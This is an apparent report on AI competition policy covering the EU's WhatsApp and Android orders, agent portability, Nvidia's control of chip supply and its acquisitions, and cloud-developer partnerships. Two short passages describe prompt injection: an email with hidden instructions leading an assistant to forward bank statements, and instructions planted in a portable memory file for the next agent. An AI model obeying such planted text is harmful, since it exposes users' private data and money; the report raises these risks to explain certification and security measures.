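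Ordinary investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and decided it in 2017, and the appeals ended in 2024. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission issued its order less than eight months after Meta changed its terms. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it and impose daily penalties until it complies.

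The Commission used competition law even though WhatsApp is also subject to the Digital Markets Act. The Act also allows interim measures, but only for an apparent breach of one of its listed duties, and Steptoe argues that none fits this case. Such a list can miss conduct that legislators did not foresee. WhatsApp's duty to interoperate, for instance, covers other messaging services but not AI assistants.

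### How rare such orders are

The European Commission adopted its previous order, against the chipmaker Broadcom, on 16 October 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *A first in 20 years EU Commission imposes interim measures on Broadcom* (2019). That was less than seven years before the Meta order. The Commission's press release wrongly dates the Broadcom order to 2009, which would make the gap 17 years.

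The Meta order is the second interim measures order under the current regulation, which has applied since 2004. The first was against Broadcom, and the last one before that was in 2001 against IMS Health, a company that sold data on pharmaceutical sales. The law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* notes that national authorities use interim measures more often, particularly in France.

The two earlier cases ended differently. The Commission had told Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in its contracts with six manufacturers. Broadcom settled about a year later and agreed to suspend such terms for seven years. In the IMS Health case, the EU court suspended the order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

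### Meta's objections and appeal

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision in October. The Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, as MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports.

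The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp seems the most serious. So many people already use ChatGPT through its own app that OpenAI can probably compete without WhatsApp. A small company such as Luzia may depend on it much more. According to Steptoe, a decisive question in the main case will be whether assistants need the access or merely find it attractive. The Commission could lose on this point even though its interim order was reasonable on the evidence it had.

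Meta also complained that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This was partly misleading, because the order covers replies to users, which were apparently free for other businesses too in June. Meta resumed charging for them on 1 October, so an airline now has to pay to answer a customer's question on WhatsApp, while OpenAI can answer one in Europe for free.

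That is hard to justify as a permanent arrangement. A final decision could instead let Meta charge AI companies the same price as other businesses. This would treat companies equally and cover some of the cost of running WhatsApp, but a high price for everyone could still keep free assistants out.

Ribera argued that the order placed little burden on Meta because the company only had to return to its earlier terms. She also denied that the order protected European companies from American ones, pointing out that half of the complainants were from the United States.

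Outside Europe, Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. It charges their providers in Brazil, where the competition authority intervened in January 2026, and has let them send messages for free in Türkiye since 15 October.

### Eleven features of Android

The Android decision requires Google to build new interfaces, whereas the WhatsApp order restored rivals' access to an existing one. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act obliges Google to give other companies free and effective access to the phone features that its own services use. The Commission began working out what this meant for AI in January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July, the same day as its decision on search data. This type of proceeding can't lead to a fine, but the measures are binding.

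The Commission counts 11 features and divides them into four groups. Google may require rivals to pass certification before using some of the features.

| Group | Feature | Certification allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invocation | Opening an assistant with a long press of the home button | No |
| Invocation | Opening it with a spoken wake word, even when the screen is off | No |
| Context | Searching data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
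| Context | Making suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Context | Receiving live input from the microphone, camera and other sensors | No |
| Actions | Carrying out tasks that apps have made available to assistants | Yes |
| Actions | Operating apps by imitating a user | Yes |
| Actions | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Resources | Using Google's AI models on the phone | No |
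| Resources | Running the rival's own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Working in the background | No |

To carry out a request such as "Order my usual from the Thai restaurant", an assistant must detect its wake word, find out what the usual order is, operate the delivery app and keep working after the user turns to something else. A rival that lacked any one of these abilities would fail at the task, however good its model was. An AI model on the phone can respond faster than one in a data centre, work without an internet connection and keep more information private.

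Both the user and the app's developer must agree before an assistant can search the app's stored data or use its built-in tasks. Google must also make some of its own apps available, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. The more flexible method is for the assistant to imitate a user by opening the app in a separate virtual window and working through its screens.

Google must introduce the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once in Android 19, by 1 August 2028. A user could then ask one assistant for directions and another to write an email. Google's duties under the Act have applied since March 2024, so users will have waited more than three years for most of these changes.

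The decision also requires Google, whenever it improves one of these features for Gemini, to offer the improvement to rivals at the same time. Google can't charge for access, restrict it to the phone's default assistant or leave the work to phone makers. Without these rules, Google could have technically complied while keeping every new ability for itself.

Phone makers can still preinstall assistants and sell the default position, as Samsung does to Google. A little-known rival will therefore have access to the same features as Gemini but may start as an app that users have to find and install.

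### Who certifies a rival assistant

Security is a good reason to check assistants that can search a phone's data and operate its apps. A criminal could send an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements, and a badly designed assistant might obey. The user would already have agreed to let it read emails and send messages, so consent alone would not prevent the theft.

Google must publish draft conditions for certification by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each assessment can take at most four weeks, so an assistant submitted in May could pass in time for the August deadline. The conditions must be objective and can cover privacy, security and system integrity, but Google can't add commercial requirements. Independent bodies will also certify assistants.

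Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this arrangement gives Google back much of the discretion the Act took away. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of conduct that could cause severe and immediate harm. Some of the conditions are vague. For instance, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and competent engineers could easily disagree about whether it is.

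The Commission took a stricter line with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how the iPhone must work with other companies' connected devices. It said that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit, and that Apple couldn't treat others as untrustworthy merely because they weren't Apple. Wolters Kluwer sees the Google decision as inconsistent with this but suggests that the Commission may consider AI agents riskier than connected devices. That would be a sensible distinction, because a faulty agent could do more harm than faulty headphones, such as emptying someone's bank account.

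The stronger criticism is that Google has a commercial interest in the result. It could give the same reason for rejecting an unsafe assistant as for rejecting a safe one that competes well with Gemini, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. The certification rules cover two of the three context features and all three action features, which make an assistant most useful. Under a better system, a body not chosen by Google would test Gemini and its rivals against the same published standard.

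Supervision may also be harder than under the Commission's April draft. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, but the final decision automatically requires one only for the last report on each feature. The final decision also replaced some requirements for specific APIs with requirements for equal results. These are harder to check, because someone has to measure whether two assistants work equally well, whereas any developer can test a published API. But Google would find it harder to satisfy a requirement for equal results with an API that exists but works badly, and the requirement won't become outdated if Google redesigns Android.

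### What access can change

Access removes one barrier to entry but not the largest, which is the cost of training a frontier model. The start-up in the WhatsApp example makes €1 per user per month once the fee is gone, which could be enough to run a business on a rented or open-weight model. If it spent €4 billion training its own frontier model, it would need about 333 million users for a full year to recover the money. The European orders are therefore more likely to increase the number of assistants than the number of companies that build the best models.

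The orders could also strengthen a company that is already large. OpenAI gains access to WhatsApp along with the start-ups, and many more people know ChatGPT than Luzia or Poke. The order may stop Meta from using WhatsApp to dominate the market for assistants but leave that market almost as concentrated. Even so, free access gives start-ups a chance to find users, which they wouldn't have had under the ban. Interaction, which develops Poke, said it was "very happy" with the decision, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

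Meta AI still has an advantage because Meta has built it into WhatsApp, whereas users have to look for a rival. Paying Google users to try Bing changed far more people's habits than asking them to choose a search engine. Giving rival assistants access to WhatsApp may therefore have only a small effect by itself if few people try them.

There is little evidence yet either way. Meta can count AI companies' messages because its billing system records them separately, but neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published figures on how many Europeans use rival assistants on WhatsApp. On Android, there will be nothing to measure until Google introduces the features in 2027.

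Forced access may also discourage companies from offering new features in Europe. On 8 June 2026 Apple said that the Digital Markets Act had forced it to postpone the European launch of its new assistant, Siri AI. The Commission rejected this, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Apple has an interest in blaming the Act, but users do lose out if they have to wait. Google faces a similar choice, since a feature it must share with everyone does less to attract people to Gemini. But it would still have reason to improve Android so that people don't buy iPhones.

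### Agents that users can take with them

AI agents could make control of access to users more valuable. An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as choosing and paying for a hotel, so whoever controls the agent can influence which businesses get customers. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, published a report on this in November 2026 called *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*.

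Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. Colville argues that if one or a few of them came to dominate, they could charge shops high commissions, favour partners and advertisers, or use personal data to charge each customer as much as possible. They could also influence what political news people see.

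Colville thinks Google, Microsoft and Meta have a head start because they can connect agents to products people already use. He lists 29 such products for Google, including Gmail, Maps and Chrome, and 18 for Microsoft. This is good evidence that they can reach users easily, but not that they will win. A market with six large companies offering similar agents is far from a monopoly, and users who dislike one agent's choices can try another.

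Switching agents could become harder as they learn about their users. Suppose an agent has spent a year learning which flights someone likes, what her children can't eat and how she writes to her boss. A rival would have to be much better to justify starting again. One remedy is to let users export what an agent has learned in a format that other agents can read. EU data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided, but it probably doesn't cover everything an agent has inferred about them.

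Open protocols, shared technical rules that anyone can use, could reduce another obstacle to switching. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to one another. If a hotel's booking system supports a common protocol, a new agent can use it without a specially negotiated connection. But supporting a protocol doesn't oblige the hotel to accept every agent, just as offering an API didn't oblige Meta to keep admitting ChatGPT. Interoperability mandates can add that obligation.

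Portable memories create security risks of their own. A file that describes someone's health, finances and family would be very useful to a thief, who could use a fraudulent app to trick people into handing it over. An attacker could also plant instructions in the file for the next agent to follow. Letting users inspect and edit their memories before moving them would help, though many would probably approve the transfer without looking.

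Developers might also invest less in learning about users who can easily take the results elsewhere, and they might charge more from the start, as in Xu and colleagues' model of forced openness. One compromise would make facts and preferences portable but let each developer keep its methods for acting on them. A user wouldn't have to explain her children's allergies again, and a developer would still gain from building an agent that plans dinner better.

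## Nvidia and the chip supply chain

An AI company with free access to WhatsApp or Android still has to pay for chips. Most of the specialised chips that train and run AI models come from one American company, Nvidia, which depends on a handful of other companies to make them. The supply of these chips is much more concentrated than the use of AI models.

### Concentration at each step

Nvidia designs AI accelerators, chips that carry out a huge number of simple calculations at once, but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuits. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

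Akimitsu calculated the HHI for these steps as he did for the models, using the figures available in July 2026. For comparison, his HHI for model usage on OpenRouter was 1,149.

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 4,174 |
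| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | One company, about 86% | Not calculated |

As he did for the models, Akimitsu left out suppliers that his sources group together. For packaging, this leaves only the leader's 90% share, which gives an index of 90² = 8,100. Even if a single company held the other 10%, it would add only 100 points, so the omission hardly matters. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and its index of 4,174 is consistent with shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators because he has only the leader's share, but that 86% alone would contribute 86² = 7,396 points.

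The market shares are less reliable than the calculations based on them. The 86% is an analyst estimate, and the packaging and memory figures come from market research firms. Akimitsu uses cloud companies' revenue as a stand-in for their computing capacity. The lithography score follows from ASML, a Dutch company, being the only maker of EUV machines.

Some of the market boundaries are also debatable. The packaging figure covers a technique that TSMC developed, so a market that included other companies' techniques would probably look less concentrated. A share of accelerator sales can leave out the chips that Google makes for its own use. If Nvidia sold 86 of every 100 accelerators on the market and other companies made the equivalent of 40 more for themselves, Nvidia's share of the total would be 61%, which alone would still put the index above 3,700.

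Akimitsu measures concentration by country instead of by company for the minerals used in chips and power equipment. China produces about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804. This isn't comparable to ASML's score, because Chinese refiners could be competing hard with one another. But a government can restrict all of their exports at once through licences. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

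### Higher prices and lost supply

A concentrated input can do harm by becoming more expensive or by becoming unavailable. If manufacturers keep using the same amount of it, then:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.9%, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. Akimitsu therefore considers a loss of supply the main danger with minerals.

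Accelerators are different because they make up so much of the cost of AI. Akimitsu cites Epoch AI's estimate that servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. A 10% rise in server prices would raise the total cost by 6%, and every developer that buys or rents computing power would eventually pay more.

Several monopolies in a row can also be worse for customers than one, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. Suppose an accelerator costs $20,000 to make, and data centres would buy 40,000 at $60,000 each but only 20,000 at $80,000, with demand falling steadily as the price rises. A single monopolist that both designed and made the chips would charge $60,000 and earn $1.6 billion. If the designer instead buys from a manufacturer that also has a monopoly, the manufacturer charges the designer $60,000, and the designer charges customers $80,000. Customers pay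 $20,000 more per chip, and the two companies together earn only $1.2 billion. Nvidia and TSMC may avoid some of this loss by negotiating volumes and prices together, but splitting a chain into more monopolies wouldn't help customers.

### How far antitrust reaches up the chain

Akimitsu argues that competition authorities have the least power over the most concentrated steps, because these are under foreign or state control. An American merger review can't control Chinese refineries or create a second maker of EUV machines. He concludes that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead.

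The argument that foreign ownership shields ASML from antitrust action is partly right, though location seems to be the smaller obstacle. The European Commission has jurisdiction over ASML, and US antitrust law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct harms American commerce. But ASML's monopoly would be lawful if the company simply built a machine that nobody else could. The foreign ownership argument doesn't apply to Nvidia, which is an American company.

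Industrial policy can do more where a country became dominant by building factories. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but does 93% of the processing. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. A government could guarantee to buy from a new plant at a minimum price, so that a temporary price war wouldn't ruin the plant.

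Electricity is another bottleneck, but it has no dominant supplier for an antitrust authority to pursue. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid.

### Why customers buy from Nvidia

Nvidia became dominant partly by making very good chips. A chip that does more work per unit of electricity is especially valuable when power is scarce. Suppose a data centre could earn $1 billion a year with a rival's chips. If Nvidia's chips did 20% more work from the same power supply, the data centre could earn up to $1.2 billion, so its owner might pay far more than 20% extra for them.

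Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that programmers use to write code for its chips. Programmers learn CUDA because so many data centres have Nvidia chips, and data centres buy Nvidia chips because so much code already works on them. This is an indirect network effect, and it makes switching expensive. If a rival's chips were 30% cheaper but a company had to spend $50 million to rewrite and test its software, a company with a $1 billion chip budget would save $300 million on chips and gain by switching. A company with a $10 million budget would save only $3 million, so it would do better to stay with Nvidia.

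Training a large model can take thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Nvidia acquired much of its networking technology by buying Mellanox for $6.8 billion. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions, according to *NVIDIA Receives Unconditional Phase 1 Clearance for Mellanox Acquisition* (2019), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Nvidia. Nvidia can now sell a complete system, while a company that makes only accelerators has to ensure that its chips work well with other companies' equipment.

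Large customers can also reserve scarce manufacturing capacity. Suppose the packaging lines can finish 100,000 accelerators a month and Nvidia has booked 70,000. Its rivals can then sell at most 30,000 between them, however good their designs are. This would be ordinary purchasing if Nvidia needed the capacity, and advance orders can help suppliers pay for new factories. It would look much more like foreclosure if Nvidia booked capacity it didn't expect to use.

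Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the financial year that ended in January 2025, which means it spent about $25 producing and supplying its products for every $100 of sales. If that is a fair measure of marginal cost, its average markup (price divided by marginal cost) was about 4. Part of the gap between price and cost pays for research, and part reflects a shortage of chips. The high margin explains why so many companies want to enter this market.

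### Customers that design their own chips

Some of Nvidia's strongest challengers are its own customers, and *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) mentions rising competition from them. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which they use in their data centres and rent to other companies. AMD sells accelerators that compete directly with Nvidia's. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, and OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips that would use six gigawatts of power.

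These buyers are large enough to justify the cost of adapting their software. Smaller companies benefit if a cloud company does that work and rents out the result, but they then depend more on that company.

If these challengers succeeded, the market for accelerators would become less concentrated, but the markets that supply it would stay about as concentrated as they are now. Google, Amazon and AMD also rely on TSMC and the same three memory companies. If half of Nvidia's sales moved to them, TSMC's share of advanced packaging would hardly change.

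### The Hugging Face deal

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models and data. Developers can find and download a model there, adapt it and publish the new version. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to choose and run AI.

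The price for Hugging Face is $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Fortune (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying for a strategic position at the centre of open-source AI more than for Hugging Face's current business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Hugging Face's chief executive approached him about a sale.

The main worry is that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products, a possibility that Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises. It could do so without blocking anyone. Hugging Face might recommend Nvidia's models first, make Nvidia's chips the default for running a model, or fix software problems on those chips sooner than on AMD's. Nvidia might also learn which developers were testing a rival's chips and offer them discounts.

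Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and support different clouds and accelerators, and that developers won't have to use Nvidia chips to build on the platform or run models through it. These pledges cover access much better than prominence, because Nvidia could keep all of them and still make its own chip the first option on every page.

A small amount of steering could be very profitable. If Nvidia sold $200 billion of chips a year at a gross margin of 75%, a 0.1% increase in sales would add $150 million to its gross profit, as much as Hugging Face's entire revenue. But Nvidia earns money when people run almost any open model on its chips, so it has good reason to keep Hugging Face popular. Developers could move their models to another site if Hugging Face became obviously biased, though a new site would have few users at first.

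The US Justice Department is reportedly asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The original Reuters story relies on two unnamed people, and the department and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

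The purchase adds little or nothing to Nvidia's share of accelerator sales, so the presumption based on the HHI probably won't help the government. The government would have to show that Nvidia could use the platform to weaken competitors and would gain by doing so. The FTC made this kind of argument in December 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia abandoned that deal two months later. Instead of suing to block the Hugging Face purchase, an authority could make the promises of neutrality legally binding and extend them to rankings and defaults.

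### Why a $12.93 billion deal can escape EU review

In the United States, whether companies must report a deal depends mainly on its value, and this deal is worth almost 100 times the minimum. The EU's merger thresholds are based on sales instead. Normally, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in annual sales within the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face would be well below that even if all its customers were European. An alternative test lowers the threshold to €100 million, but Hugging Face would need to make most of its sales in the EU to reach it.

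A sales test spares small businesses the cost of a review. But it works badly for a company that gives away most of its services to attract users, because the buyer is paying for what the company might earn later or for how it could help the buyer's other products. Germany and Austria therefore also have thresholds based on a deal's value, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the deal. Bologa quotes their warning that Europe could escape dependence on particular AI models only to become dependent on Nvidia's chips. That concern may justify an investigation, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to review a merger.

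### The Run:ai case

A court case over Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai concerns the limits of that power. Nvidia agreed to buy the Israeli company in 2024 for about $700 million. Run:ai's software divides work among GPUs so that fewer sit idle. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2024) told the Commission that the software could significantly improve the performance of Nvidia's GPUs, which already led the market.

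Run:ai's negligible sales fell below both the EU and Italian thresholds. But Italy's competition authority can "call in" a smaller deal if it sees concrete risks to competition. The deal must also meet one of Italy's two sales thresholds, or the companies' combined worldwide sales must reach €5 billion. Italy called in the Run:ai deal and then asked the Commission to review it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. The Commission agreed on 31 October 2024.

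The Commission approved the deal without conditions that December. Data Center Dynamics reports that the Commission found Nvidia dominant in data-centre GPUs but thought the company had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to stop them working with rival software. The Commission also thought customers had enough alternatives to Run:ai.

Nvidia sued anyway, arguing first that Article 22 doesn't allow referrals based on such loosely defined national powers (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). Nvidia relies on a September 2024 judgment about Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, in which the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission couldn't accept a deal from a national authority that had no power to review it. Italy did have such a power, but the court hadn't considered whether a power to call in deals below the usual thresholds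 was enough. Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late.

The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, is due to rule on 16 December 2026. (Some accounts name the Court of Justice, which would hear the case only on appeal.) At a hearing in March, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts, according to *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026).

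A win for Nvidia wouldn't undo its purchase of Run:ai. If Nvidia won on the first argument, the Commission would lose its main way of reviewing deals below the thresholds, perhaps including the Hugging Face deal. If Nvidia won only because Italy was late, authorities could keep using the same route if they acted sooner. The law firm Weil counted eight EU countries with call-in powers in early 2025 and expected a defeat for the Commission to increase pressure for new legislation.

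Nvidia's complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, because a company should be able to work out in advance who can block its deal. But a strict sales test would let a dominant firm buy promising start-ups before they earned much. An EU threshold based on price, like Germany's, would catch large purchases such as Hugging Face and give companies a fairly clear rule. It would miss cheaper deals, so the Commission might still want some power to call them in for review.

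### The Groq licence and the hiring of its founder

A company can also avoid the merger thresholds by licensing a competitor's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia made such a deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Stan values the deal at $20 billion. Cloud companies had already made similar deals with AI developers.

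The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc (2026), which is based on a New York Times report. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing but seems unlikely to try to reverse the deal.

Nvidia would have had an obvious reason to avoid a merger review. If a company with 86% of accelerator sales merges with one that has 0.6%, the HHI rises by 2 × 86 × 0.6 = 103 points, which is enough for the agencies to presume that the merger is illegal. Nvidia would therefore face that presumption if it bought almost any competing chipmaker. This shows a possible motive but doesn't prove that Nvidia acted on it.

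Stanciuc explains that the case may be hard to prove because merger law generally looks for a change of control. Groq still exists, other companies can license its technology, and its engineers can work where they like. Enforcers would have to show that the deal still had the effect of a merger, and the best evidence would probably be what happened to Groq afterwards. If Groq stopped developing competitive chips because its leaders had left, the market lost a challenger much as it would have in a merger. The argument would be much weaker if Groq kept improving its products or another company used its technology to compete.

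An Nvidia spokesperson said the deal promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. Groq's technology may reach more customers through Nvidia, but whether Nvidia should have submitted the deal for review is a separate question.

### Alleged pressure on chip buyers

The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells its chips. Investigators are reportedly looking at whether Nvidia pressured buyers, a question that Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* also mentions. The claim that Nvidia ties chip supply to other purchases remains unproven.

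Nvidia could tie its networking equipment to its accelerators without a written contract. Suppose a rival's networking equipment costs $2 million less than Nvidia's, but a customer believes that buying it would delay its Nvidia accelerators by three months. If the delay would cost the customer $10 million, it would buy both products from Nvidia, and the rival would lose the sale despite its lower price.

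A standard economic objection to this theory is that if customers want the chips enough, Nvidia could raise the chip price and let them buy networking equipment wherever they like. Tying makes more sense if Nvidia wants to weaken companies that might later help customers use other accelerators. Nvidia might also have an innocent reason to deliver complete systems first, such as fewer technical faults. An investigator would need to compare how long similar customers waited when they bought only the chips and when they bought complete systems.

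France is separately investigating Nvidia, and ARTICLE 19 notes that the case concerns Nvidia's CUDA software. In July 2026, the French authority said its work was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A case about software could matter more than one about mergers to smaller customers, who are the least able to pay to rewrite their code for other chips. But an order to make CUDA work on other chips would be hard to enforce if Nvidia kept changing both the software and the hardware.

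### Export controls and Chinese open-weight models

US policy on chips can also reduce competition between models, because Chinese developers release many of the open-weight models that limit what closed developers can charge. Systems such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 rival leading American models on benchmarks at a much lower cost (Fortune, 2026). Akimitsu counts 79 frontier models from Chinese organisations in 2025 and 68 from American ones.

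The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. A developer that can't rent these chips has to use fewer or weaker ones, so training takes longer and it can test fewer ideas.

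The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Suppose each new open model equals the best closed model of six months earlier. Slowing from a release every six months to one a year would then increase the newest open model's average lag from nine months to 12, so closed developers would face weaker competition.

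Companies elsewhere can keep running the Chinese models they have already downloaded, so the effect should build gradually. Chinese developers may also find more efficient methods or buy more chips from Chinese manufacturers. If the extra demand helps those manufacturers improve, Nvidia could eventually face stronger competition abroad.

The rule is meant to protect national security, and a government may reasonably accept less competition in return. It could offset some of the loss by supporting open-weight developers in other countries. Nvidia may also fill part of the gap, since it has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and can profit from selling the chips that run them. Free models would then remain available, but more of them would come from the company that already dominates chip supply.

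## Microsoft, OpenAI and alliances that stop short of merger

Nvidia gained Groq's technology and founder without buying the company. The largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have built even closer ties with AI developers, also without buying them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A developer that relies on one of these companies for money, chips and customers would risk a lot by offending it, even if the company doesn't control the developer's shareholder votes.

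Much of the money comes back to the investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend all of it on the investor's cloud. If serving the developer costs $2.5 billion, the cloud company has given up only $2.5 billion for shares worth $4 billion. It also risks less than an ordinary investor, because it can rent the same data centres to someone else if the developer fails. One cloud company made this point in an internal document cited in the FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

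### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft then built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI and said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total and paid $11.7 billion of it, according to a summary of Microsoft's accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).

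OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI also plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). That is about 19 times what Microsoft had promised to invest in OpenAI.

The two companies changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026. The table draws on the announcement by Microsoft (2026) and a report by Quartz (2026).

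| Subject | Before | Since 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud services | Azure had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's models for customers, with some exceptions | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, which could depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence | The same percentage until 2030, whatever OpenAI builds, up to a total cap |
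| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The companies haven't defined "first", which could mean a period of exclusivity or just a place among the initial sellers (index.vn, *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*). The new terms also removed the risk that Microsoft would sue OpenAI over its deal with Amazon.

Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. It earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter, it earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

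### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

By January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Both reportedly held non-voting shares. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's. US companies generally don't have to notify the antitrust agencies when they buy non-voting shares, so even investments this large can go ahead without advance review.

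Anthropic buys computing power from both Amazon and Google, which gives it more bargaining power than OpenAI had under its exclusive contract with Microsoft. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could move some work to Google, though it would have to adapt software written for Amazon's chips. Anthropic has also helped Amazon design those chips, even though it has placed a large order for Google's.

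The alliances now overlap. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Microsoft's investment in Anthropic at up to $5 billion, and Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in one quarter. The investment makes an exclusive alliance less likely, but a company with shares in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. That reduction is probably small for Microsoft, because its stake in OpenAI is far larger.

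### What the FTC staff found

The FTC opened its study in January 2024, using a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies supplied material until September. A year after the study began, the staff published their findings with many passages blacked out. The staff didn't judge whether any of the partnerships was illegal.

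AI chips were so scarce in late 2023 that developers reported waiting months to rent them on the major clouds. One cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Some partners received discounts much larger than some advertised ones. The staff didn't collect the prices other customers negotiated privately, so they couldn't tell whether the partners had a special deal or the usual terms for a very large buyer.

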